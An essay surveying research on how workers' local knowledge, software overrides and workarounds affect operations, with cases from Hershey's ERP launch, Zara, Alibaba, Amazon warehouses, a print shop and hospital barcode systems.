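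For the order of 200 steel brackets, the MES has a due date, a list of steps and a standard time for each. The scheduler may also know that the steel supplier's Tuesday deliveries often come on Wednesday, and that the only person who can set up the press properly is on leave on Thursday. Someone could enter both facts in a database, but they would soon be out of date. On another order, the scheduler might need to know which customer will accept a late delivery if someone calls in time.

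In later field studies, published in 1995 and 1997, McKay's group and the Dutch researcher Wiers found that schedulers tried to change the situation rather than take it as given. This particularly affects constraints. Suppose a machine has 44 hours of work in a 40-hour week. Software with a fixed limit of 40 hours will work out which job should be late. A scheduler may arrange four hours of overtime so that no job is late. The limit in the model was only the usual working week, so the company did not have to choose a job to delay.

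Portougal and Robb (2000), in *Production Scheduling Theory*, came to a similar view from their consulting work in Australasia. They wrote that capacity is seldom fixed, that managers often negotiate for enough of it to make scheduling fairly easy, and that the sequence often hardly matters. If a plant plans a week at a time and can make any product within a day, it may be able to run the week's jobs in any order and still meet its targets. Portougal and Robb concluded that scheduling theory was relevant in few settings. If nearly all sequences are equally good, the scheduler's knowledge about sequences also has limited value, because a person cannot improve much on the software's sequence.

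Factories were slow to adopt scheduling software in this period. Wiers and van der Schaaf (1997), in *A framework decision support in production scheduling tasks*, reported that people still did most scheduling by hand despite a great deal of research. They proposed dividing the work between people and software according to the type of production, and illustrated this with four cases. The approach makes sense if some units are stable enough to resemble the textbook problem while others depend on daily improvisation. Low adoption alone is weaker evidence that schedulers knew better than the software, because factories may also have found it too expensive or difficult to use.

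These studies are old, and computers can now recalculate a schedule far more quickly than they could in 1988. That deals with part of the original complaint, but the software still depends on someone to report what has changed. Larco Martinelli, Fransoo and colleagues (2020), in *The scheduler's balancing act of sensing and reacting*, followed schedulers at a Fortune 500 firm and found that they not only make decisions but also handle information, responding to requests and disruptions from suppliers and customers. A company that automates the decisions and then removes the scheduler may find that nobody is collecting the information the software needs.

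### Hershey's failed launch in 1999

Some writers blame a famous software failure at Hershey, the American chocolate maker, on local knowledge that was never recorded. In July 1999 the company switched on a new enterprise resource planning (ERP) system. The magazine CFO put the system's cost at $115 million and reported that it replaced scores of older systems for stock, orders and other functions. By mid-September, Hershey was still trying to fix its order processing and shipping. Its warehouses filled with undelivered candy while Walmart and Kmart bought extra Halloween stock from competitors. Third-quarter sales were 12.4% lower than a year earlier, and earnings were 18.6% lower. The business technology magazine Baseline estimated that Hershey lost about $150 million in sales that year.

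The local-knowledge explanation concerns where Hershey kept its candy. In *hershey's back on track*, a blog post about Baseline's article, Dash (2002) thought the simplest cause was that the software was not set up for stock outside the regular warehouses. Before the holidays, workers put boxes wherever they found space, including rented warehouses and empty rooms. SupplyChainBrain's *Hershey's Bitter Lesson in ERP Implementation* (2008), which summarizes an Industry Week article, adds that nobody had entered these rooms in the system as storage points, so the ERP had no record of what was in them. The practice had worked under the earlier, more manual system. If this account is right, the missing knowledge was local but not tacit, since any worker who had stored boxes in a spare room could have told the project team.

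Hershey did store candy in this way. Its director of distribution, David Menicheschi, told the trade magazine SupplyChainBrain that the company had opened six buildings in the Northeast for overflow stock, in addition to three existing annexes, and had also used space in its factories. But he described a different problem with the annexes. Most lacked the space, information systems and equipment to prepare customers' orders, so Hershey had to shuttle goods back to its distribution centers. Better records would have shown where the candy was, but Hershey would still have had to move it before shipping it.

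The evidence that the software had no record of these rooms is also secondhand. Hershey refused to give Baseline interviews, so the magazine relied on insiders, former employees and public statements. The Industry Week article appeared nine years after the event.

There is better evidence for other causes. *Who's going to call Hesheys?* (Wesloskie, 1999), a mailing-list post, excerpts an October 1999 Wall Street Journal report that says Hershey had planned to start in April, a slow period. Development and testing took too long, so the company moved the launch to July, when Halloween orders begin to arrive. It also switched on a large part of the system at once, with software from SAP, Siebel and Manugistics. Retailers said, and Hershey confirmed, that the trouble lay in getting orders into the system and sending their details to the warehouses. Orders that never reached a warehouse would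 have failed even if the records of every storage room had been perfect.

The two explanations could be connected. By 2001, Hershey's SAP software checked each order against available stock before passing it on. If the 1999 system worked the same way, candy in an unrecorded room could have held up an order long before a picker went to look for it. None of the accounts shows how often this happened.

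Hershey was also short of shipping capacity before the launch. Hershey Foods' *Proxy Statement* of March 2000 says that its distribution system came under stress in 1998, after it bought the candy maker Leaf and increased its number of products by 30%. According to Menicheschi, many Leaf shipments weighed between 2,300 and 3,000 pounds, while Hershey mostly shipped full truckloads. If a truckload is about 40,000 pounds, the same weight of candy could now be split into 13 to 17 orders. Hershey closed Leaf's distribution sites and moved the products through its own warehouses without changing the warehouses. Hershey Foods' *Proxy Statement and 2000 Annual Report to Stockholders* (2001) adds that a lack of dock doors at peak times made the software's troubled start worse.

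By the next peak season, from July to October 2000, the system was working well. Hershey had fixed the remaining faults, its employees had more than a year's experience with the software, and the company had opened a new distribution center with 160 dock doors. Because these changes overlapped, it is impossible to tell from the recovery which of the original problems had mattered most. Hershey closed six of its overflow sites by the end of that year, but the new center was not in full use until November, so some of those sites may still have been open while the software was performing well. That would be slight evidence against the storage rooms as the main cause.

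Unrecorded storage probably contributed to the failure, but the evidence is much stronger for the rushed launch and the shortage of shipping capacity. The launch also affected how much local knowledge could reach the project team. When Hershey opened the new distribution center, it sometimes had about 30 people working through detailed test cases. It then moved stock between its own sites for six weeks before shipping anything to customers. Workers who use a system under these conditions can find a missing storage room or an impossible instruction while it is still easy to correct. In July 1999, workers would have found such faults while Halloween orders were coming in.

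CFO magazine advised companies installing ERP software to change their business processes rather than the code, because altered code causes trouble at every upgrade. It also warned that department heads would offer "excellent reasons why the new system won't work on their turf", and treated these objections as resistance that senior managers had to overcome. Some of them surely are resistance, but a department head who objects that the software has no entry for the spare rooms is reporting a gap in the planning model. The project team has to check an objection to know which kind it is.

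## When overriding the software helps and when it hurts

A worker who overrides the software may know something that its planning model leaves out, as the supermarket managers who moved orders to quieter days probably did. Other workers override it out of habit or to avoid extra work. Researchers have studied the results in warehouses, shops and delivery fleets, and several found that overrides lost time or money on average.

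### Better information and awkward instructions

Packers in Alibaba's warehouses deviate from the packing algorithm's instructions for 5.8% of packages, typically by using a larger box. Sun and colleagues found that these deviations increase packing time, and larger boxes also use more material. The researchers call a deviation an "information deviation" if the packer had a better solution, and a "complexity deviation" if the instruction was too awkward to follow exactly.

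Suppose the algorithm prescribes a small box for a kettle and four mugs. One packer takes a larger box because the mugs need padding that the algorithm did not allow for. Another takes a larger box because everything fits in the small one only if the kettle goes in upside down with its handle in one corner, and finding that arrangement takes too long. The company's records will look the same in both cases.

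Alibaba could reduce these changes without knowing the reason for each one. The researchers trained a model to predict which packages packers were likely to move to a larger box, and a new version of the algorithm adjusted the instructions for those packages in advance. For two weeks in August and September 2018, Alibaba randomly assigned orders to the old or the new algorithm. Sun and colleagues say the trial involved 757 workers and 782,360 packages. Of the packages the model flagged, packers moved 23.8% to a larger box under the new algorithm, compared with 29.5% under the old one. Average packing time for these packages fell by 4.5%.

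If the new instructions already allow for a larger box, packers have less reason to switch, so part of the fall in switching is automatic. The shorter packing time is better evidence that the new instructions were an improvement. It probably came from packers spending less time trying to make a small box work. This does not prove that they had been right to take a larger one, since an ideal packer might have filled the small box quickly. But Alibaba has to plan for its actual packers, and a plan that saves cardboard in theory is less useful if they struggle to carry it out. Even a complexity deviation can therefore point to a drawback that the objective leaves out.

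### An average loss with gains on newer products

The clearest measured loss from overrides comes from a retailer of replacement car parts, whose software removed products that sold poorly. Merchants overrode about half of its decisions. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, found that these overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. They lowered profits on mature and declining products but raised them on products whose sales were still growing. The experiment is valuable because merchants choose which decisions to override, so simply comparing overridden products with the rest could mislead.

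This is probably because a newer part has little sales history. A merchant may know that a popular car is just reaching the age at which its water pumps fail, and may keep stocking a pump that has sold badly so far. After a part has been on sale for 15 years, its sales figures probably reflect most of what the merchant knows about it.

Suppose growing products bring in a fifth of the retailer's profit, and overrides raise the profit on them by 5%, which adds 1% to total profit. If overrides still lower total profit by 5.77%, they must lower the profit on all other products by about 8.5%. Banning all overrides would avoid the loss, but banning them only for mature and declining products would also keep the extra 1%. Someone who saw only the average effect would have no reason to consider the partial ban.

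In two field experiments at a firm whose managers could change an algorithm's prices, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues also found large differences between overrides. The changes could reduce profits, especially when the researchers had predicted they would be poor. This suggests that a company could question doubtful changes before they take effect and let the others through.

### Old habits at Zara

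The Spanish fashion retailer Zara uses software to recommend price cuts in its end-of-season sales. In a 2008 pilot in two countries, the software raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. Zara left the final decision to the manager responsible for each country. Because managers' incentive pay depended on the revenue they generated, the company expected them to follow the recommendations.

*Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) examined how managers responded to the software's recommended prices in Zara's sale at the end of the autumn–winter 2010 season. Managers accepted 61.0% of the recommended prices in countries where Zara owned the stores, and 46.4% where franchisees ran them. When they disagreed with the software, they more often chose a lower price than a higher one. They commonly cut prices that the software recommended leaving alone.

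Before Zara had the software, managers divided the remaining stock by the current rate of sales to see how long it would last. If it would outlast the sale, they usually cut the price. Suppose a store has 100 dresses and four weeks left in the sale, and sells 20 a week at €20. The stock would last five weeks, so a manager following this rule would cut the price. At €15 the store would sell 25 a week, clearing all 100 dresses for €1,500. At €20 it would sell only 80, but for €1,600. The store does better by keeping the price at €20, unless getting rid of the 20 unsold dresses costs more than €100.

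Many managers seem to have kept using the old rule. In countries where Zara owned the stores, each extra week the stock was likely to last raised the chance of an override by about 0.9 percentage points. The software already had the stock and sales figures, so managers who reacted to them were not adding local knowledge. The supermarket managers in van Donselaar's study also reacted partly to recorded figures, but they were probably allowing for a cost that the software ignored. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca found no such mismatch at Zara, where both the software and the managers' pay were meant to increase revenue.

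Managers also tended to merge groups of products that had different prices, which left them with fewer prices to set. Managers in countries with Zara's own stores overrode the software more often when there were more prices to consider. Franchise managers overrode it slightly less often in those cases, perhaps because they were content to leave the harder problems to the software.

In 2011, Zara began showing managers a measure of the revenue they had achieved, which had no clear effect. In 2012 it added the same measure for the previous year, and franchise managers' acceptance of the recommendations rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to managers in the other countries. Seeing an extra number would have given managers little reason to stop cutting prices if they had been responding to something happening in the local shops, so many of these overrides probably reflected a mistaken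 goal.

This evidence is weaker than evidence from a randomized trial because Zara changed the screens for everyone at once, and the managers in the comparison group had asked for the changes. The franchise managers who had accepted the fewest recommendations increased their acceptance by 15 points, while those who had accepted the most reduced theirs by about 5. Some of this convergence may be chance, because unusually high and low figures tend to be less extreme the next time. The study also does not measure how much revenue any particular override gained or lost.

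### Advice that means extra work

Workers may also ignore software because following it takes more effort. Kawaguchi (2019), in *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, tested an algorithm that chose drinks each week for individual vending machines in the Tokyo area and used the resulting sales to improve its next selection. The algorithm raised revenue in simulations. According to a summary by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (2023), it failed to do so in the field because the workers who looked after the machines mostly did not follow it.

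Workers said they ignored the advice mainly because it gave them more work, even though they had an incentive to increase sales, according to an earlier summary by HKUST (2022). High-performing workers were more likely to ignore it. In another part of the experiment, Kawaguchi asked workers to predict the sales of new products and used their answers as the algorithm's starting estimates. Some workers then began to follow the advice, and high performers were more likely to do so. Their predictions may have improved the advice, or they may have trusted it more because it included their opinions.

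It is hard to say how much the company lost when workers ignored the algorithm, because the expected gain came from a simulation. In a review of earlier research, Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul (2025, *Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery*) note that not using the advice did not lower performance. Changing the drinks in a machine also takes time. If the algorithm aimed only to increase revenue, some of the workers' refusals may have saved the company more in labor than they cost it in sales.

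### An optimum that nobody drove

Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul's own study reports a much larger loss. It uses records of 1.4 million parcels delivered in Shanghai over six months by couriers for Cainiao, Alibaba's logistics division. The predicted travel time for the couriers' routes was a median of 54% above the computed optimum. Couriers chose the optimal route's next stop only 47% of the time.

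The researchers computed this optimum themselves afterwards, and they did not know what navigation tools the couriers had. A courier who exactly followed a route from Cainiao would count as deviating if that route differed from the researchers' route. The 54% is therefore a comparison with the researchers' calculation and does not measure the harm from overriding instructions.

The researchers took distances from a public map and trained a model to predict speed from the locations, the time of day and the day of the week. The speed accounts for time spent delivering the parcel as well as driving. They then looked for the order of stops with the shortest total predicted time. The final analysis covers 54,390 routes with 3 to 19 stops, because long routes took too long to solve.

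The predictions were rough. The model explained about 60% of the variation in speed, measured on a logarithmic scale, in data not used to train it. Couriers took a median of 51% longer than predicted even on the routes they drove. Routes optimized with such predictions will tend to look faster than they are, because the calculation favors trips whose times the model underestimates. A factory's software similarly tends to choose the machine whose recorded time is too short. Nobody drove the optimal routes, so their real travel times are unknown.

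Trips of less than 100 meters were especially hard to predict, presumably because little of the time is spent driving. On routes without any such trips, the median excess over the optimum was 24%. These routes tended to have fewer stops, which explains part of the difference, but the excess was still smaller among routes of similar length, falling from 29% to 19% for the shorter routes and from 80% to 52% for the longer ones.

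The researchers also had no information about the customers or the parcels. A courier might put off a delivery to an office until after lunch because nobody answers the door before then, or deliver a bulky parcel early to make room in the van. Both decisions could save time over the day but would look like waste in this analysis.

Still, the couriers probably did waste some time. They strongly preferred nearby stops, which can lead to a poor route. Suppose a courier on a straight road has one stop 2 minutes to the east, another 8 minutes to the east and a third 3 minutes to the west. A courier who always goes to the nearest remaining stop will drive 2 minutes east, 5 minutes back to the western stop and 11 minutes to the last one, 18 minutes in total. Going west first takes 3 + 11 = 14 minutes.

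The researchers also checked whether couriers were avoiding traffic that the model didn't account for. If they were, the routes predicted to be worst should have gone better than predicted, but there was no such correlation. Couriers who had worked more days gave less weight to distance, as expected if the preference for nearby stops was partly a beginner's mistake. Their average excess was 83%, compared with 125% for less experienced couriers, but the medians were almost the same, at 54% and 55%. Experience seems mainly to have prevented very bad routes.

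### A test for knowledge that the software lacks

A driver may notice something important that is not in the software's data and still make worse predictions overall, because the driver uses the rest of the information badly. Comparing the driver's accuracy with the software's therefore does not show whether the driver knows anything extra. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, propose a test for such knowledge. They take cases that are identical in the software's data and check whether a person's judgments still help to predict their outcomes. If the judgments do help, the person is using information that the data lack, and no algorithm trained only on those data could replace it.

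Let X be the data available to the model, Y the outcome and Ŷ the person's prediction. The test starts from the hypothesis that once X is known, Ŷ gives no further information about Y. The researchers pair cases with the same X and toss a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap the person's two predictions. They count the resulting errors and repeat this many times. If the person knows nothing beyond X, the real predictions should do about as well as the swapped ones. If the real predictions have fewer errors than nearly all the swapped versions, the person probably knows something more.

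Suppose a driver has 40 stops, which form 20 pairs that look identical in the routing software's data. The driver says in advance which stops will have a long delay. In the end, 8 of them do.

| Number of pairs | Stops with a delay | Stops where the driver expected one | Effect of swapping the predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | One in each pair | The correct one | Two more errors per pair |
| 1 | One | Both | None |
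| 1 | One | Neither | None |
| 12 | None | One in each pair | None |

The driver expected 20 delays and was right about 26 of the 40 stops, or 65%. The software predicted no delays and was right about 32, or 80%. But in six pairs of stops, the driver expected exactly one delay and exactly one occurred, and the driver picked the correct stop every time. Someone without extra information would have had a one in two chance with each pair, so the chance of getting all six right was 1 in 64, or about 1.6%.

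The company could use the driver's predictions alongside the software's, but should not replace the software's with them. Delays occurred at 7 of the 20 stops where the driver expected them (35%) and at 1 of the 20 where the driver did not (5%). The software's data gave no reason to treat the two groups differently. A planner who knew what the driver expected could allow more time for the first group.

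Alur and colleagues applied their test to emergency-room doctors deciding whether to admit patients with acute bleeding in the stomach or gut. The data covered 3,617 patients at three hospitals in one health system. Doctors can use the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk based on nine facts such as blood pressure and pulse. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and a discharge as correct if the patient neither died nor had to return to hospital within 30 days.

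| Basis for admission | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | High-risk patients admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' own decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% |

"High-risk" here means patients who later had one of the bad outcomes. The doctors missed almost none of them, but admitted many people who could have gone home. Using a score above 2 would have produced more correct decisions overall and only slightly more missed cases.

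The doctors nevertheless passed the test. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with the same nine facts, swapping the doctors' decisions would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in only 2. So large an imbalance would almost never happen by chance. One possible reason is that doctors can ask whether a patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely but are not part of the score. The evidence of extra knowledge comes from only 44 of the 1,000 pairs. In the other 956, swapping made no difference, either because the doctors had made the same decision for both patients or because both patients had the same outcome.

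The test assumes that the person's judgment does not affect the outcome, but a driver who expects a delay may avoid it by visiting at another time, which makes the prediction look wrong. A company could reduce this problem by asking drivers for predictions on a sample of routes that they drive as planned. The test also needs many nearly identical cases, which are hard to find when the software has hundreds of facts about each one. Passing it shows only that the current data are incomplete, so the doctors might have less to contribute if the hospital recorded blood thinners and added them to the score.

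### When an override is likely to help

An override helps when the person's extra information improves the decision more than their mistakes harm it. This is most likely when the software has little data on something people can easily observe. The car-parts merchants improved on the software for newer products, whereas Zara's managers often reacted to stock figures the software already had.

Managers may also know things about their staff that are not in any database. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, studied Peru's environmental enforcement agency, which randomly assigned its analysts to receive cases from either managers or an algorithm. Replacing the managers with the algorithm reduced the share of cases completed on time by 5 percentage points, while giving analysts a suggested completion date raised it by about 4 points. A manager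 might know that one analyst works quickly on mining cases and another already has a difficult investigation to finish. The study took place in an office rather than a warehouse, but assigning jobs to people is also a main function of warehouse software.

People who can override software do not always do so when their judgment is most useful. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* describes a field experiment in which store managers departed from a system's orders most when its forecasts were good, and were more likely to comply when the forecasts were poor and their own judgment would have been more useful. The researchers call this a "compliance trap", and think managers defer to the system when demand is hard to predict and trust themselves when the task seems easy. A company that wants to benefit from its managers' knowledge may therefore need to tell them when the software's forecasts are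 uncertain.

The size of an override is not a reliable guide to its value either. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite one study in which only small departures from a recommendation helped and another in which only large ones did.

Some valuable overrides are also too rare for a short study to detect. Suppose 999 out of every 1,000 overrides cost a company €5 each, but one prevents a loss of €10,000, perhaps because a worker notices that a refrigerated truck has broken down and refuses to load it. The company gains €10,000 − €4,995 = €5,005 from the thousand overrides. A study of 200 of them has about an 82% chance of including none of the valuable ones, and would then find that every override lost money. The company still needs evidence that such valuable cases occur, because anyone can defend a bad habit by saying that it might prevent a disaster one day. It can look for them in past accidents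 and near misses, and ask workers what they saw when they refused an instruction.

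## How workarounds keep operations running and hide faults

Zara and Alibaba had records of when workers departed from the software, so they could count these cases. Workarounds are harder to count because they often leave no record or a false one. Much of the evidence comes from ethnography, in which researchers observe and talk to people at work over a long period. It can show in detail how a workaround operates, but it rarely shows how common one is or how much money it saves.

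### How a workaround arises

Alter (2014), in *Theory of Workarounds*, drew on about 300 articles about hospitals, offices, factories and call centers to explain how workarounds arise. A workaround requires an established way of working, a goal, an apparent obstacle to that goal, and someone who can think of another method and carry it out. Mistakes do not count because they are unintended. Alter's definition includes workarounds that involve no software and those that benefit only the worker. Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk (2019), in *Conceptualizing Workarounds*, found that researchers had used the word for different things, so a finding about one kind of workaround may not apply to another.

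Inbound Logistics' *The High Cost of Hidden Workarounds* gives an example from a distribution center. The barcodes on shrink-wrapped pallets of water warp, so the conveyor scanners cannot read them, and staff have to enter thousands of pallets by hand to get the water onto trucks.

In Alter's account, the worker next thinks of possible workarounds and compares their benefits, drawbacks and risks. Suppose it takes a minute to type in the pallet's number, but only two seconds to scan the undamaged barcode on another pallet of the same water. If the worker scans the other barcode, the warehouse management system (WMS) will record the wrong pallet as having left the building. The worker's choice may depend on whether the company rewards speed, whether anyone is likely to notice, whether the workaround seems dishonest, and whether the worker knows what the record is for. Röder and colleagues (2014),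 in *A Situational Perspective on Workarounds*, also found that employees weighed risks against benefits. The benefit is usually immediate and local, while the harm may fall on someone else. If the bottler later recalls one batch of water, the warehouse may not know which customers received it.

The first improvisation takes seconds or minutes. If the barcodes keep warping, it may become routine within days or weeks, and somebody may tape a readable barcode beside the scanner. *Workarounds as Generative Mechanisms*, a study of how such practices change organizations, reports that a workaround can spread when co-workers see it or hear about it. The study also reports that a workaround may become official practice or lead to a redesign if the organization has a suitable way of dealing with it. For example, the warehouse might ask the bottler to print the barcode on a flat label. Managers may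 also forbid the practice or never find out about it.

Some workarounds outlast their purpose. Alter cites a factory where engineers had trouble connecting a new grinding machine and set up a temporary manual procedure. The operators came to depend on the procedure and stopped the engineers from removing it, so the factory never made full use of the machine's precision.

Alter adjusted the theory to fit the examples, so their fit is weak evidence for it. The search also found no accounts of workarounds that people considered but rejected. The theory is a useful list of things to look for, but it cannot yet predict which obstacles will lead to a workaround.

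### Repairs, targets and easier work

Some workarounds correct for a fault in the software or its instructions. Alter describes engineering analysts whose software gave wrong answers for pipes carrying hot fluids. They knew from experience that they could get the right answer by entering the temperature coefficients as though the pipes would run cold.

Other workarounds satisfy a metric. Social workers at a children's agency, under pressure to meet production targets, logged some cases as complete while still holding them for further review. They did this partly to serve the families properly, but anyone reading the figures would have thought the agency was keeping up with its work.

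People also use workarounds to save themselves trouble. Alter mentions many reports of medical, accounting and factory staff who logged on once and let their colleagues use the same session. This avoided repeated log-ins but left inaccurate records of who had done what.

A company can learn something different from each of these examples. The engineers had found an error in a calculation, the social workers had a target they could not properly meet, and the log-in procedure was too tedious for busy people. But the workers' purpose is often hard to tell from the records, and one action can serve several purposes. Workers asked to explain a shortcut also have a reason to describe it as a repair.

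### A print shop and its workflow system

In *Workflow From Within and Without*, Bowers, Button and Sharrock (1995) studied a British printing company with more than 2,000 staff. The company had taken over a government department's printing at three sites, two in northern England and one in London. The contract required it to record work on the shop floor in real time and to present reports at monthly audit meetings. The company installed a system the researchers call PF2. Operators used keypads around the shop to enter their names, the job number, the start and finish of each process, and the materials they had used and wasted.

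The print operators already had their own ways of keeping work moving. One would start a long run on a digital machine and scan the next few jobs while it printed, and a colleague would take over at lunch. If a customer ordered the same report every month, the operators might print the covers before the order arrived. They also listened to the machines, because a change in pitch could mean that a paper tray was nearly empty, and whoever was closest could refill it.

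PF2 could not represent much of this. It treated each job as a series of processes, with one operator per process and one process at a time per operator. An operator who had logged the long run could not log the scanning as well. When three people worked on a large job together, they had to decide whose name to enter, and the other two might appear idle. People covering a lunch break had to use PF2 as if they were the absent colleague. Nobody could log a job that had no number yet, so the covers printed in advance did not appear in PF2. A complicated job could take several minutes to enter, and two copies took about as long to record as 20,000.

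The London site got around some of these problems with two of PF2's own functions. The "gang job" function let operators enter one total for several jobs, which PF2 then divided equally among them. If one customer had ordered 2 copies of a page and another 200, PF2 would record 101 sheets for each. A job printed entirely on white paper could appear to have used 0.09 sheets of blue. The company risked sending out wrong bills, so operators could use this function only for very similar jobs. The "labour charge" function let an operator record a task after finishing it, even if another was still in progress. But the operator had to keep a separate note of the time, and managers could not see the task while it was under way.

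The northern sites made a bigger change. Printers there went back to their usual way of working and wrote the details on the paper docket that traveled with each job. At the end of the day or the next morning, one administrator typed everything into PF2. The department still got an account of what it was paying for, but the company no longer had real-time information about the shop floor.

The London site had worked overtime every week since the contract began. In six months it had cleared its in-trays during the working day only once, after PF2 had been out of action for three days. This fits the printers' complaints, though one episode doesn't prove that PF2 caused the backlog. Bowers and colleagues did not conclude that the department was wrong to ask for such a system, and they thought PF2 might even be a reasonable choice for a company that had included the extra work in its bid.

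PF2 disrupted the work only because the printers had to describe their work in terms that did not fit it. It did not choose the next job or control the machines. Software can therefore cause workarounds even if it leaves every decision to the workers.

### Enterprise software in a government agency

Enterprise resource planning (ERP) software is supposed to be hard to evade, because all departments share data and follow the same procedures. Boudreau and Robey (2005), in *Enacting Integrated Information Technology*, studied a large government agency that had introduced an ERP system. At first, employees avoided the system as much as they could. Many attended few or none of the voluntary training sessions. Many also kept filling in paper forms and had the data entered by "power users", colleagues who knew the software well. Later they began to use the system themselves, but in ways its designers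 had not intended. They had learned by improvising, with encouragement from project leaders, power users and other colleagues.

Nevo, Nevo and Pinsonneault (2016), in *A Temporally Situated Self-Agency Theory of Information Technology Reinvention*, list some of what the employees did. They entered data in batches, as they had with the old system, although the new one was meant to receive each transaction as it happened. They bypassed a security feature that logged off inactive users. They kept printing documents because they thought they needed paper records. When they could not change the amount on a purchase order line, they added another line. According to Alter, one employee also recorded a credit card payment in a field meant for a statistical code.

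The extra line on the purchase order corrected the total, but it could mislead anyone who used the order lines to calculate an average price. Suppose the agency orders a printer for €450, the price rises to €500, and an employee adds a second line for €50. The average would be €250, although the agency bought one printer for €500.

Batch entry looks more like an old habit, like the Zara managers' use of their former rule for cutting prices. It may have suited the person typing, but other departments had to work with figures hours or days old. So some of the late data that planners complain about may come from workers who prefer to enter it late.

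### Targets in Amazon's warehouses

In the print shop and the government agency, people mostly worked around software that made their jobs harder to do or record. Amazon's warehouse workers also have to reach a target that the software measures. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) reports two years of research on these workers. One researcher followed three online communities run by workers, two on Reddit and one on Discord, and interviewed 16 members who worked at 16 different US warehouses. The researchers had no access to the warehouses and interviewed no managers. The interviews are good evidence that certain practices exist, but not of how many workers use them.

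Each worker has a "rate", the number of tasks completed per hour. According to workers' online discussions, new pickers had to reach about 200 items an hour, rising to 420 at peak times. Scanners also show the time between a worker's scans. A gap of more than three to five minutes may count as "time off task", which the worker has to explain to a manager. One worker said that more than two hours of it led to instant dismissal.

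Workers had several tricks for raising their rates. A picker whose route was too spread out could log out of the scanner for five minutes. The orders still had to go out, so the system gave the route to someone else, and the first picker would probably get a better one after logging back in. This raised the first picker's rate but lowered the other's. The company gained nothing, because somebody still had to walk the long route and the orders left later.

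Another picker used a printer on a cart to copy the barcodes for items and their shelves, then scanned the copies without going to each shelf. The picker said that people who did not do this kept making the same trips back and forth because the computer directed them to. If so, the copies made up for a poor route as well as raising the picker's rate. But scanning a shelf's barcode is supposed to confirm that the worker is at the shelf, and scanning a copy does not confirm this.

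A worker putting away ten copies of a book was supposed to scan a copy, shelve it, scan the shelf and repeat this for each copy. One worker instead scanned the same copy and the shelf ten times, then shelved all ten books in a pile. This probably saved time, and the stock record would be correct as long as the worker had counted correctly.

Workers also used tricks to get a little more rest. They made breaks slightly longer by leaving the last item before a break unscanned until they came back. Friends at neighboring stations scanned items for each other to prevent a gap in the record. The workstations had no chairs, so people sat on cases of water.

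The software also recorded people's work incorrectly. It logged one worker as on break for an hour when she had been working, and a stopped conveyor could lower the rates of everyone who depended on it. Managers could correct such errors, and workers said it was easier to get a correction if they got on well with their managers. One worker said that some managers also hid hours in the system to improve their own productivity figures. Executives who relied on those figures would not have known how much labor the work had taken.

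Cheon and Erickson compare the tricks to the "work games" that the sociologist Michael Burawoy described in 1979. Burawoy had worked in a factory where machine operators tried to beat their quotas, partly for the pay and partly because winning relieved the boredom. They felt in control of their work while producing more for their employer. Cheon and Erickson think most of the tricks at Amazon also serve management's goals, because they keep productivity rates high.

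This is convincing when a trick makes the work faster, as the pile of books probably did, but less so for the abandoned route, which raised a worker's measured rate without moving any more goods. If managers set future targets from recorded rates, the tricks could also raise the target for people who don't use them.

### Wrong stock records

Operations software bases each plan on the records left by the last one, so a workaround that falsifies a record can cause trouble after the job is finished. For example, a picker might take an item from the nearer shelf but confirm the farther one. If each shelf starts with ten of the item and pickers do this ten times, the records will show ten on the nearer shelf and none on the farther one, when the reverse is true.

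| What happens | WMS record: near shelf | WMS record: far shelf | Actual stock: near shelf | Actual stock: far shelf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Pickers take ten from the near shelf and confirm the far one | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Staff find the near shelf empty and correct its record | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

After the pickers have taken ten, the total in the WMS is still correct, so comparing totals would not reveal the problem. When the WMS sends someone to the empty shelf, staff correct the record for that shelf, which leaves the WMS with no record of any stock. It may then show the item as sold out to customers, order more, and send the new delivery to the far shelf, which is full.

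The opposite error can last even longer. Suppose a shop's software orders more of a product when the recorded stock falls to three. The record shows four, but the shelf is empty. Nobody can buy the product, so the record stays at four and the software never places an order. In the sales history, customers will also appear to have lost interest. An employee who sees the empty shelf could correct the record in a few seconds.

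Stock records are often wrong. In *Inventory Record Inaccuracy*, DeHoratius and Raman (2008) examined nearly 370,000 records from 37 stores of one retailer and found that 65% were inaccurate. Theft, breakage and miscounts also cause errors, so this figure does not measure workarounds. Differences between stores accounted for only 2.7% of the variation in inaccuracy, while differences between product categories accounted for 26.4%. A few careless stores cannot explain most of the errors, and the way people handle particular goods probably matters more. Inventory audits helped reduce the errors.

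The figure also affects how to judge workers who distrust the software. If most of the stock records in a store are wrong, a manager who checks the shelf before accepting an order may be acting sensibly, even if the ordering formula is very good.

### Costs to safety, honesty and workers

*Why Managers Tolerate Workarounds* (2014), a study of two organizations, reports that research mostly associates workarounds with worse performance and that only a few studies find improvements. This may be partly because people notice workarounds more when they go wrong, since a failure can lead to an investigation and a success usually gives no reason for one.

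Workarounds can have serious consequences. Many hospitals use barcodes to check that a nurse is giving the right drug to the right patient. A study that Alter cites found 15 types of workaround for these systems. Staff attached copies of patients' barcodes to doorjambs, computer carts and their own belts, and carried prescanned drugs for several patients at once. They often had good reasons, such as failing batteries or a wristband that a patient had chewed. But scanning a code on a doorjamb does not show which patient is in front of the nurse, so the hospital recorded a safety check that nobody had made.

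In another example, nursing home software blocked excessive doses of medication. Staff got around the block by entering several smaller doses, when they should have questioned the order with a pharmacist or doctor. To them, this was probably much like typing in a number that a scanner could not read, since the software was stopping them from filling an order. But the block was correct, and people who do not know why a rule exists can easily mistake a safeguard for a fault.

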